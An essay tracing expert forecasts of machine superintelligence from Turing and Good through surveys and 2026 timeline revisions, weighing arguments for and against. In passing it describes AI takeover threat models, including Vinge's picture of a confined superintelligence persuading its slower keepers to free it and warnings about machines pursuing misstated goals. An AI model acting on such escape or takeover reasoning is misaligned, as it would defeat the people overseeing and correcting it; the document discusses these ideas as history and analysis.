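# How stable expert predictions of machine superintelligence have been, and why they persist

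## What is being predicted and what counts as stability

Machine superintelligence is a hypothetical form of artificial intelligence (AI) that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field. Researchers, writers and members of the public have predicted it since the 1950s, and for just as long others have said it is impossible or very far off. Whether these predictions have changed depends a good deal on what one tracks, because people have used the same few words for quite different machines, and a prediction usually combines several beliefs that can change separately.

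### Superintelligence, human-level AI and the intelligence explosion

The usual definition of superintelligence comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) described an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills and general wisdom. A later wording, now standard, describes a mind that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance "in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Müller and Bostrom, 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*). The definition leaves open how such a mind works and whether it is conscious. It excludes companies and the scientific community, which can do things no individual can but are worse than a single brain at many others, such as holding a real-time conversation.

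Human-level AI is a looser term for a machine that matches people across cognitive tasks, so surveys need a more specific definition that respondents can put a date on. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which they defined as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical human. One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) used the same term for a much more demanding milestone, when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Most later surveys of AI researchers have used this stricter definition. Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents about "full automation of labour" (FAOL), the point at which, for every occupation, machines could be built that do it better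 and more cheaply than people. Although the two milestones sound almost the same, respondents put FAOL about seventy years later than HLMI. Grace and colleagues could not say how much of that gap came from the wording alone, but it is a reason not to compare dates from differently worded questions.

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress speeds up sharply. The statistician I. J. Good named it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), reasoning that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a clever enough machine would do it better than people. Grace and colleagues defined it for their respondents as technological progress becoming more than ten times faster within five years. Predicted dates for superintelligence depend on the explosion, because superintelligence would arrive almost as soon as human-level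 AI if the explosion happens quickly, but could take decades longer if it stalls or never starts.

Many past predictions of "superintelligence" are predictions of human-level AI. In 1972 the AI researcher Donald Michie polled 67 computer scientists about computing that showed intelligence "at adult human level". Müller and Bostrom asked for a date only for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). They then asked how likely superintelligence was within two years and within thirty years of HLMI. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2040 and a 75% chance of superintelligence within thirty years after that, so anyone who quotes 2040 as the experts' date for superintelligence may be wrong by decades. Good's forecast is an exception, because he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine, one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, would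 exist before the end of the twentieth century.

The boundary between expert-level AI and superintelligence is still blurred in 2026. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), the blogger Karthik Tadepalli summarizes a forecast of AI that matches or exceeds top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks as a forecast of superintelligence. AI could fit that description by matching the best experts, without greatly exceeding them.

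Forecasters also differ over which stage of a technology they are predicting. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted mostly by language models under human direction, distinguishes between the first existence of a capability, its wide deployment, and measurable change in the economy or society. A computer scientist who expects artificial general intelligence (AGI, now the most common name for human-level AI) by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

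### Four separate questions

A view on superintelligence usually combines answers to four questions: whether it is possible, when it will come, how fast it will follow human-level AI, and whether the outcome will be good or bad. An answer to any one of these is a core position. Proponents expect superintelligence to arrive and transform society. Sceptics doubt that it is possible, or near, or that it would change as much as proponents think.

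Whether superintelligence is possible comes before when it will arrive, since a person who thinks it impossible has no reason to date it. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) make a similar point about AGI in *Making AI Inevitable*. Whether AGI will transform society comes before whether the change will be good or bad, they argue, though public debate tends to skip to the second question. Survey designers use conditional forecasts so that even doubters can answer, telling respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and then asking what would follow.

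Beyond that, an expert can easily change one answer while keeping another, and Good is the clearest case. Over forty years, Good consistently expected machines to overtake people but gave three different answers on whether the outcome would be good or bad. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), Good left it open whether the explosion would lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. The 1965 essay opens by claiming that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a short biography written for an award in 1998, Good suggested replacing the word "survival" with "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. The filmmaker James Barrat found the passage among Good's papers and published it in a book extract, *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever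 invent*.

Predicted dates can also change while the rest of a forecast stays the same. In August 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, gave a 50% chance that a superhuman AI researcher would exist before 2029. By November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought 2027 likely, as they reported in the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They moved because of evidence about the speed of AI research at one company. Tadepalli's main objection is that this evidence has no bearing on the next step, from automated AI research to AI that beats experts in every field. That step, Tadepalli argues, may be slow if data from those other fields is hard to collect. A reader could accept everything the group wrote about AI research, bring forward the date for automating it, and keep the same view of how fast superintelligence would follow.

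The same thing happens in groups. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys by Grace and colleagues, the date by which respondents gave a 50% chance of HLMI moved thirteen years earlier, while the median estimate of the chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years of HLMI stayed at 10%.

Possibility is the hardest of the four to infer from the record. Müller and Bostrom let respondents answer "never" instead of naming a year. When asked for the year by which they would be 90% confident of HLMI, 16.5% chose "never", but only 1.2% did so at the 10% mark. Most of those who chose "never" were therefore declining to be nearly certain of HLMI, not calling it impossible. Dates can also be misread. Bostrom's 1998 paper outlined "the case for" superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century, but in a 2008 postscript he explained that he had never meant this as an all-things-considered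 forecast, and put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 at under 50%. Anyone who had listed 2033 as his prediction would now have to record a change of mind that, on his account, never took place.

### What can stay the same

Suppose two people in 2000 both predict human-level AI in 2029. In 2020, one still says 2029 and the other says 2049. Both can claim not to have changed their prediction, because the first kept the calendar date and the second kept the forecast distance, the number of years between the day of the forecast and the date it names. The second person's forecast distance was 29 years both times.

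If a forecast made in year *t* names the year *T*, its distance is *h* = *T* − *t*. When *T* stays fixed, *h* shrinks by a year every year, which is how the first person got from 29 years to 9. A forecaster can keep *h* fixed only by moving *T* a year later every year. On a graph of *T* against *t*, the first person draws a flat line and the second a line with a slope of one. The old complaint that human-level AI is always twenty years away is that forecasts follow the second line. Real forecasts need not follow either. Between 2016 and 2022, the aggregate HLMI date in the surveys by Grace and colleagues hardly moved (2061, then 2060), so the distance shrank by about seven years. The date then moved thirteen years earlier, a steep downward slope unlike either line.

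Holding something fixed doesn't in itself make either forecaster stubborn. The first may have seen progress happen as fast as expected, and the second may have learned that the problem was harder than it looked.

Arguments can also stay the same while the predicted dates change. The question that Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 is based on almost the same reasoning as Good's from 1965. Conversely, people can reach similar conclusions from different arguments. Bostrom's 1998 case rested on the growth of computing power and estimates of how much of it the human brain uses, while Lifland and colleagues rely on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up AI research. Both argue for superhuman AI within a few decades of 1998, but someone can reject one argument without rejecting the other.

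A group's forecast can stay stable while its members' forecasts change. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) compared machine-learning researchers surveyed in 2019 with a similar group from 2016. The date by which respondents gave human-level AI even odds barely moved, from 2058 to 2060. The study also included a panel of 49 people who had answered the same question in 2016, and their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076. With so few people, that shift is not statistically significant, and the new respondents dated an easier milestone (over 90% of economically relevant tasks) than the panel did (every task). Still, the group's steady date is weak evidence that individuals held steady, because people can change their minds in opposite directions and cancel out, or newcomers can replace those who left.

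A stable median can also hide a change in the spread of opinion. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had a median date of 2040 for even odds of HLMI but a mean of 2081, because some of them named years very far in the future. The median would have been the same if those people had all said 2045. An apparent narrowing can mislead too. The aggregate forecast in the 2023 survey had a thinner confidence band than the year before, but Grace and colleagues attributed this to their larger sample, not to converging views.

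### Who counts as an expert

The choice of experts can shift a forecast as much as a decade of events. Müller and Bostrom polled four groups, among them people who had attended conferences on AGI and the hundred most-cited authors in AI. The conference group, many of whom were trying to build general intelligence, gave a median of 2040 for even odds of HLMI. The other three groups gave 2048 or 2050. They also disagreed about what would come next:

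| | AGI conference group | Most-cited AI authors |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 72 of 111 | 29 of 100 |
| Even odds of HLMI (median) | 2040 | 2050 |
| Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | 90% | 50% |
| Existential catastrophe (mean) | 24% | 8% |

The median across all respondents was 2040, the same as the AGI group's, which supplied 72 of the 170 responses. The computer scientist Toby Walsh pointed out this imbalance in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) and polled a much larger sample of AI and robotics researchers. If one survey draws heavily on AGI conferences and the next on AI researchers in general, the predicted date can move ten years later even if no one has changed their mind.

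Some experts are missing from the figures because they don't answer the surveys. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire and called it biased. Müller and Bostrom followed up with a sample of people who had not replied and found no sign that non-respondents expected later dates, but the follow-up brought in only three more answers.

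AI researchers know the technology, but Grace and colleagues concede that these researchers have no special skill at forecasting. Superforecasters, people with top records in forecasting tournaments, do have that skill, but they have shown it mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a few years. Sarma and colleagues doubt that it carries over to an unprecedented event decades away. Futurists such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil extrapolate very long trends in technology, a different kind of knowledge that is much harder to score. Fisher and Severini would count a still wider range of people as experts, because they think the deepest disagreements are about how technology changes over history, a subject on which an AI researcher has no obvious advantage over a historian.

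### The position in late 2026

These predictions can now be checked against events. In the autumn of 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausibly anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In response, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that matches top experts at virtually everything by the end of 2027 at between 35% and 65%. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected other revisions: the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover possible within six to twelve months. In the defence press, Croxton's *'I was seriously wrong'* (19 November 2026) reported experts as saying that superintelligent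 AI may arrive as soon as next year. Many sceptics remain. Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings at first but grew less comfortable with them, partly because more computing power for experiments may explain much of the speed-up. The researchers whom Grace and colleagues surveyed in 2023 had already given HLMI a 10% chance of being feasible by 2027.

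## The case for superintelligence from 1951 to 2026

The forecasters who moved their dates earlier in 2026 had new evidence, but they applied it to an old argument. Its main step, that a machine able to design machines could design a better one, appeared in print in 1959. Most later versions repeat that step and add to it, such as with a reason to expect the machine soon or to fear it.

### Turing and Good

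In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme in Manchester, the mathematician Alan Turing predicted that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that at some stage people should expect the machines to take control. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early arguments about AI risk, notes that Turing also described ways in which computers might learn and improve. Elsewhere that year, in a passage that Wilks (2019) quotes in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Turing thought that even if switching the machines off "at strategic moments" kept them subservient, people would feel greatly humbled as a species.

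In the 1959 paper, which began as a lecture at IBM the previous December, Good proposed a specific mechanism in which a machine, costing perhaps $100 million, would be good enough to design a better one. At that point, Good wrote, an "explosion" would clearly occur. People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and would no longer need to work. Good expected this to be sudden because a mechanical brain would probably be of little use until it was close to some critical size. There would then be only a short time between having no very good machine and having a great many exceedingly good ones. Good wanted more work on simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, to lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

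Good's reasons for thinking such a machine possible were rougher. Electronic components might soon run a million times as fast as neurons, and people could direct their efforts intelligently, whereas evolution had produced the brain by a blind and wasteful process. He weighed these points against the large number of neurons in the human cortex.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described a path to superintelligence. He thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the expense, engineers could then probably build one with the latent intelligence of a human baby, and for a small percentage more they could reach "the baby Newton and better". They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. These cost estimates imply that the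 gap in intelligence between ordinary people and geniuses is small compared with the gap between a lizard and a person. If so, a project that reaches human level will soon surpass it, and many people who expect a fast intelligence explosion still think this.

Good also saw ways the argument might fail. A selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, though its designers could let it improve itself instead. A brain with too many neurons might be impossible to organise, just as a company can grow too large. Machine intelligence might also have a ceiling, leaving people with machines that could retrieve information, translate languages, and write music and poetry that gifted humans would find uninspired. Good thought it more likely than not that there was no such ceiling.

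Good's 1965 paper compresses all this into a few sentences. Its main addition was to define an ultraintelligent machine as one that is better than people at everything. Such a machine must also be better at designing machines, so the next step is almost automatic. But this definition also made the starting point much harder to reach, since the machine of 1959 only had to be a good enough designer.

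Even if the machine does design a better one, the definition does not guarantee that the next improvement will be as large, or that improvement will continue for long enough to matter. Good wrote only that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Good's 1965 paper was right on one technical point, that the machine would be "ultraparallel" and contain vast artificial neural circuitry. Today's leading AI systems are large neural networks running on highly parallel chips. Good also wrote that the ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that quotations often leave out.

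### Hardware, competition and accelerating returns

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted Good's passage, including the condition about docility. Vinge accepted the reasoning but complained that Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequences. Vinge wrote that such a machine would not be humanity's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The word "singularity" came from the mathematician John von Neumann, who used it for a point beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. Vinge applied it to the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, which might come from AI, computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology.

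Vinge based his timing on hardware. At a workshop in August 1992, most participants had agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw processing power in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. Vinge's own window was 2005 to 2030. He expected false starts in writing the software, so he thought self-aware machines would probably need hardware much more powerful than the brain. He also described what failure would look like. If single neurons compute far more than most people believed, the computers of 1992 might be ten orders of magnitude less powerful than the brain, and hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips.

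Competition is Vinge's most important addition. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic or military advantage that outlawing such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first", so even governments in deadly fear of the outcome would carry on. Fisher and Severini point out that this argument was missing from Vinge's first statement of the idea, in 1983. Good's 1962 paper did mention rivalry, but as an oddly mild hazard. Good supposed that an American and a Russian machine would meet at a summit conference and decide to connect themselves into one, which might lead to world government.

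Vinge argued that competition makes the machine both inevitable and dangerous. Rules strict enough to keep a machine safe would make it less capable than an unrestricted rival, and developers would then favour the rival. He also thought that locking the machine up would fail. He suggested that a person confined to a house by masters who think a million times more slowly could surely, over years of the prisoner's own time, come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. The argument about competition depends on how people and governments behave, so no amount of progress in computing can confirm it. It is also much stronger than anything Good needed, because Good argued about what would follow if someone built the machine, while Vinge concluded that the Singularity will happen if it can.

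Kurzweil turned the hardware trend into a general law. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that people expect the future to resemble the recent past because they extrapolate the current pace of change, even though that pace is rising. Kurzweil claimed to find at least double exponential growth, in which the rate of exponential growth itself grows, across a wide variety of technologies, including computing. On this view, the twenty-first century would contain something like 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. In *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)*, Kurzweil (2004) attributed the acceleration to positive feedback, in which each stage of evolution produces more capable methods that then create the next stage. For example, evolution produced humans, who made technology and now use it to make better technology.

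Kurzweil agreed that exponential growth in any single technology levels off in an S-shaped curve, but held that a new technology then takes over, so that overall progress follows a "cascade of S-curves", each steeper than the last. The idea of accelerating progress is older than computers. Fisher and Severini trace it to the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the doubling rate of coal extraction to a "Law of Acceleration", and later extended it to thought. Adams expected progress to become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest.

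Kurzweil reached Good's conclusion with far more data than Good, who had very little. But the mechanism Kurzweil proposed is so general that it also covers the formation of chemical structures after the Big Bang. One can reject Kurzweil's law and keep Good's argument, and many proponents did something close to this. The Singularity Institute, a research group that sought to make the consequences of an intelligence explosion good, suspected that AI was mainly a software problem that needed new insight. It did not expect Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, to solve that problem.

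### Chalmers's formal version

Academic philosophers had largely ignored the argument until Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, wrote it out as premises and a conclusion, so that an opponent would have to say which premise was false. Slightly shortened, the premises are:

1. There will be human-level AI before long.
2. If there is human-level AI, there will soon be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
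3. If there is AI of that kind, there will soon be superintelligence.

Chalmers defined superintelligence as intelligence at least as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse. But his timescales were loose, with "before long" meaning within centuries and "soon" meaning within decades. Every premise also carries the qualification "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. Vinge argued that competition would prevent one kind of defeater, deliberate restraint. Chalmers left the probability of defeaters open, which makes his conclusion weaker than Vinge's and easier to defend.

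Chalmers gave two arguments for human-level AI. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people should be able to do the same much faster. Good made a less careful version of this second argument in 1959.

Getting from human-level AI to AI smarter than any human depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers called a method extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't obviously extendible. Brain emulation is doubtful too, because a more accurate copy of a brain is not more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, since researchers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Chalmers's argument was new, and it has held up well, since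 developers build today's systems with machine learning.

The last premise is Good's, and Chalmers identified the assumption missing from the 1965 paper. This assumption, the proportionality thesis, holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation of machines is 10% more intelligent than the one that designed it, intelligence grows by a factor of 1.1 to the power *n* after *n* generations, and passes 100 times its starting level at the forty-ninth. But Chalmers also considered diminishing returns, in which a gain of 10% leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The product 1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × ... never passes about 1.22, so the machines keep improving forever but end up only about a fifth more intelligent than when they started. Both sequences begin with the same 10%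 gain, so an observer who sees one machine design a better one cannot tell which sequence is under way.

Chalmers distinguished an intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff had described in 1985. If computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and the researchers are themselves programs running on the new computers, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, and the next six months. The total, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, is four years, by which time speed would be infinite if there were no physical limits. There are limits, but Chalmers saw no reason to think that human brains are anywhere near them. Either explosion could happen without the other, though each would make the other more dramatic.

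Some critics deny that intelligence is a single thing that anyone can measure and compare between people and machines. Chalmers showed that the argument for superintelligence works even if they are right. It requires only an ability that amplifies itself, such as programming, and a correlation between that ability and the ones people care about. If programming ability correlates with scientific reasoning, an explosion in programming would bring about an explosion in scientific reasoning. Whether the correlation holds is a separate question for each ability, and Chalmers thought it more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

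### Bostrom's surveys and the danger of wrong goals

Chalmers avoided the problem of dates by speaking of centuries. Bostrom had estimated the brain's computing power in his 1998 paper, but in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) he turned to polls of researchers, including those he had run with Müller. From these he cautiously concluded that human-level machine intelligence had a fairly sizeable chance of arriving by the middle of the century, and a smaller but real chance of arriving much sooner or much later. He had already stated the case for superintelligence as a probability in 2009, arguing that it depended on technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, both of which he thought likely but not certain.

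Using surveys this way was a reasonable response to decades of failed extrapolation, but it makes the argument rely on researchers' opinions, and some researchers hold those opinions because they have read Good, Vinge or Kurzweil. To that extent, the surveys are not independent evidence that the argument is sound. They are better evidence that people other than enthusiasts take it seriously, although Müller and Bostrom's poll drew heavily on AGI conferences.

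Bostrom's book also made misaligned goals the main danger. Good had asked in 1959 for machines with "the aim of serving human beings", and the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in 1960 that people might react too slowly to correct a machine. Before Bostrom's book appeared, the Singularity Institute had summed up the worry as "Indifference, Not Malice". An AI could harm people without resenting them, because it could find other uses for the scarce resources they depend on. *The Singularity Controversy* (Eden 2016), a report based on several years of conferences and a book of essays on the subject, found that nearly all careful accounts reject the idea of a robot uprising and locate the danger in indifference. Bostrom built his book around ideas that others had already raised, and Fisher and Severini credit it with a huge influence on elite opinion about existential risk.

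None of this is evidence about whether superintelligence is coming, since a machine with harmless goals could go through the same intelligence explosion. More recent work has widened the list of dangers again. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a paper from the research organisation Forethought, treats AI takeover as one of many challenges, along with takeover by the people who control superintelligence and disputes over the rights of digital beings.

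### Good's premises in 2026

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists three claims that many people working on AI safety now accept. The first is that within a few years AI will do most of the work of building better AI, which will speed up progress dramatically. The second is that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than the most capable humans at virtually every cognitive task. The third is that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly after it arrives, whereas electricity took decades to do so. Williams doubts the predicted speed and scale of these changes.

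All three have a counterpart in Good, but the order has changed. In the 1965 paper, the ultraintelligent machine comes first and causes the explosion. In Williams's list, the automation of AI research causes the explosion, and superintelligence is the result. The later version needs much less to get started, since AI only has to be good at AI research. Chalmers had pointed out that the process could in principle begin below human level, with any system able to improve itself. Good had in effect said the same in a 1959 lecture, where the first machine only had to be "good enough". The 2026 case is closer to that little-read lecture than to the widely cited 1965 paper.

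The other recent statement comes from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who lectured at the International Monetary Fund's meeting in October 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 477*, told the audience that the singularity had begun, and quoted Vinge's sentence that progress will be much more rapid "when greater-than-human intelligence drives progress". His examples include AI systems that write software better than most engineers, that supplied core insights for mathematical results, and that helped design drugs now in trials. This is far more evidence than Good had, but it shows AI contributing to progress at the frontier, not yet greater-than-human intelligence driving it.

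| Good's premise | Evidence in the 1960s | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do the most demanding intellectual work | Programs that played draughts and proved elementary theorems | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis; rapid growth in the length of software tasks AI can complete |
| They can help design better machines | None | AI writes code and speeds up research at AI companies |
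| Each better designer builds a still better one, with no early levelling off | None | No direct measurement |
| The result transforms society | None | Early results in science and software; the rest is forecast |
| The machines remain docile | None | None for superintelligence, which does not exist yet |

Evidence for the first premise has changed the most. In 1962, Good's example of machine reasoning was a program's proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. In November 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic, working with the company's model Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. Williams cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person, has doubled about every seven months since 2019 and every three to four months since 2024. Good's fallback,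 a machine that translates and writes uninspired poetry, would have been a fair description of language models in the early 2020s, but it no longer covers what they can do in mathematics. Tests of software and mathematics still cannot establish the much larger claim about "every intellectual activity."

In 1965, the premise that machines can help design machines was conjecture, but there is now some quantitative evidence for it. Clark reports that Anthropic's researchers produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. METR estimates that progress at the company is about twice as fast as before. The two figures have different baselines, so their ratio would be misleading. Even so, a tenfold rise in code alongside a doubling of progress suggests that writing code was not the only constraint on research, or that much of the extra code adds little.

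The explosion depends on the proportionality thesis, which proponents in 2026 define better than Good did but still have not measured. A doubling of speed is a single gain, like the first 10% in Chalmers's example, and is compatible with both runaway growth and growth that soon levels off. Telling these apart would require knowing how much each new generation of AI speeds up the building of the next, over several generations and with computing power held fixed. The faster doubling of task lengths since 2024 looks encouraging for proponents, but companies also spent far more on computing in those years, so the trend alone cannot show how much of the acceleration came from AI helping to build AI.

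Good wrote in 1965 that a superintelligent machine would transform society "in an unimaginable way", but he did not elaborate. Proponents now predict a rate of change, such as a century of technological progress in a decade. Clark argued that the whole of science will speed up "in the coming years". That would reverse the trend of the past half-century, in which each new idea has required more and more researchers. People will be able to check this prediction, but so far the evidence for a reversal is only a set of striking examples.

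Proponents in 2026 still use Good's argument for how superintelligence would arise, but they start it from a lower point and state its assumptions more clearly. The reasons for expecting superintelligence soon have changed completely. Good compared electronics with neurons, Vinge extrapolated hardware trends, Bostrom consulted surveys, and the proponents of 2026 point to measured progress on real tasks. Someone who thought Good's date groundless in 1965 could consistently accept a near date now. Good's condition that the machine be docile has grown from half a sentence into a field of research, but no one can yet test it on the kind of machine he had in mind.

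## The case against, from Turing's list of objections to 2026

The objections to superintelligence are slightly older than the case for it. In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson argued in a lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of emotions it felt. Turing quoted the lecture in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) and answered it, along with eight other objections to the idea that machines could think. His test was whether a machine could pass for a person in typed conversation. None of the nine objections is directly about superintelligence, but any that rules out a machine as capable as a person also rules out a far more capable one.

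### Turing's nine objections

The theological objection and the objection from extrasensory perception have almost disappeared from technical debate. According to the first, thinking belongs to an immortal soul, which God has given to people but not to machines. Turing replied that this would limit God's power, since an omnipotent being could give a soul to an elephant or a machine if He saw fit. Extrasensory perception troubled him more, because he thought the statistical evidence for telepathy was overwhelming. He imagined an interrogator who asks both players to name the suit of a hidden card. A telepathic man is right 130 times out of 400, while the machine guesses at random and is right 104 times, so the interrogator can tell them apart. Turing's remedy was a "telepathy-proof room". The objection no longer needs refuting, because few scientists now believe in telepathy.

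Turing also described a "heads in the sand" objection, that thinking machines would have such dreadful consequences that people should hope and believe they are impossible. He thought it called for consolation rather than refutation. *Can I say, now machines can think?* (2023), a paper that revisits Turing's list, treats the possibility of machines supplanting people as a real threat today. Fear of thinking machines was a motive in 1950 for denying that they could exist, but many of the people who fear them most now are also those who most expect them.

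Jefferson's objection from consciousness is still common. Turing replied that, on a strict reading, the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be that machine. The same is true of other people, but we politely assume that they think. He imagined an examiner asking a machine why its sonnet compares someone to a summer's day rather than a winter's day, and doubted that Jefferson would dismiss sensible, sustained answers as an easy trick. Language models can now hold this sort of conversation, and people still disagree about whether they feel anything. That disagreement matters less for superintelligence, because a machine that felt nothing could still meet Bostrom's definition, which leaves consciousness open.

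The mathematical objection relies on proofs by Kurt Gödel, Turing himself and others that any particular machine has limits. Suppose a machine answers yes-or-no questions about what other machines will do. Someone could build a second machine that asks the first to predict what the second will do, then does the opposite, so the first must either answer wrongly or never answer. People can see this from outside, so perhaps human minds can do something that machines can't. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose later developed this idea at length. Turing replied that nobody had proved that human minds are free of such limits, and that outwitting one machine is not the same as outwitting all of them at once. The AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't affect the theorems, but it makes it harder to believe that they mark a practical boundary between mathematicians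 and machines.

A broader group of objections takes the form "you will never be able to make a machine do X". Turing's examples of X include using words properly, learning from experience, falling in love, doing something really new, and enjoying strawberries and cream. He thought people were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, narrow and short of memory, much as English children might decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. Machines have since learned from experience and used words well. The objection about enjoying strawberries and cream remains, but it is a form of the consciousness objection.

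Sceptics kept adding objections. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a long report in *Fortune*, described the psychologist Ulric Neisser's view that human thought grows with the person, is bound up with emotion, and serves many motives at once, none of which was true of any existing or proposed program. One researcher replied that perhaps nobody would want to copy all of these traits. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon argued that a sufficiently complex program would one day surprise even its makers, and that critics would then have to call it creative or change their definition of creativity.

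The last of the common objections comes from the mathematician Ada Lovelace, who wrote in 1842 that Charles Babbage's planned Analytical Engine could do only what people knew how to order it to do. Turing replied that machines frequently surprised him. He argued that people who think machines can't surprise us are assuming that anyone who knows a fact instantly sees all its consequences. He also proposed building a simple "child" machine and educating it, and said its teacher would often know little about what was going on inside it. Developers now train AI in much the same way, and they understand little about how the resulting systems work.

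Turing's answers are better than most of the objections, but they don't prove his view. He admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments for it, and that only the experiment would settle the matter.

### Wiener and Samuel on control

Wiener (1960) turned Lovelace's claim into a dispute about control. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, he argued against the popular assumption that nothing can come out of a machine unless someone has put it in. His main evidence was an IBM checkers (draughts) program that adjusted its strategy by studying past games. After ten to twenty hours of play and instruction, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener concluded that its maker no longer had fully effective control of it.

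Wiener thought these machines were dangerous because they were fast, not because they were cleverer than people. He expected the brain to stay ahead at some level for a long time, but warned that people might understand what a machine was doing only after it had finished. He argued that if nobody can intervene in time, it is essential that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". He imagined a bottle factory that maximises output until its owner goes bankrupt with six months of unsaleable bottles, and a machine trained on war games that wins on points at the cost of national survival. He also compared the problem to slavery, in which owners want a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, although complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, cites Wiener's article as an early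 warning that it is difficult to align machines with what people actually want.

Arthur Samuel, who had written the checkers program, replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes* reproduces the main part of his reply. Samuel argued that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under the programmer's rules. Pessimists Archive, a newsletter about past fears of technology, includes a phrase that the other version omits: "Wiener to the contrary, nothing comes out which has not been put in". Samuel thought anyone who disagreed had to believe either that magic exists or that the human will is an illusion.

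Samuel and Wiener could both have been right. A machine may pursue only its programmer's purpose but work out the intermediate steps itself, and the programmer may not foresee those steps or may have stated the purpose badly. Samuel had a good answer to the fear that machines would rebel, but he said much less about machines that obey too literally. Wiener didn't blame the machines either. When *U.S. News & World Report* asked him, in "Machines Smarter Than Men?", whether computers might get the upper hand, he said there was definitely a danger, and that it was essentially one of intellectual laziness.

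By 1964 Samuel accepted most of the mechanism behind Good's intelligence explosion. According to Burck, he expected programs that would instruct one machine to design and build a more powerful one. But he insisted that someone would first have to show the machine how, which would take a higher order of understanding than the machine was meant to simulate, so people would always stay on top. His own checkers program is a problem for this argument, because he knew how to make a machine learn the game and it then played better than he did. He said it won only through memory, accuracy and speed, which let it do in seconds an analysis that would take a person years. That may be true, but a machine with the same advantage in scientific research would be extraordinarily powerful.

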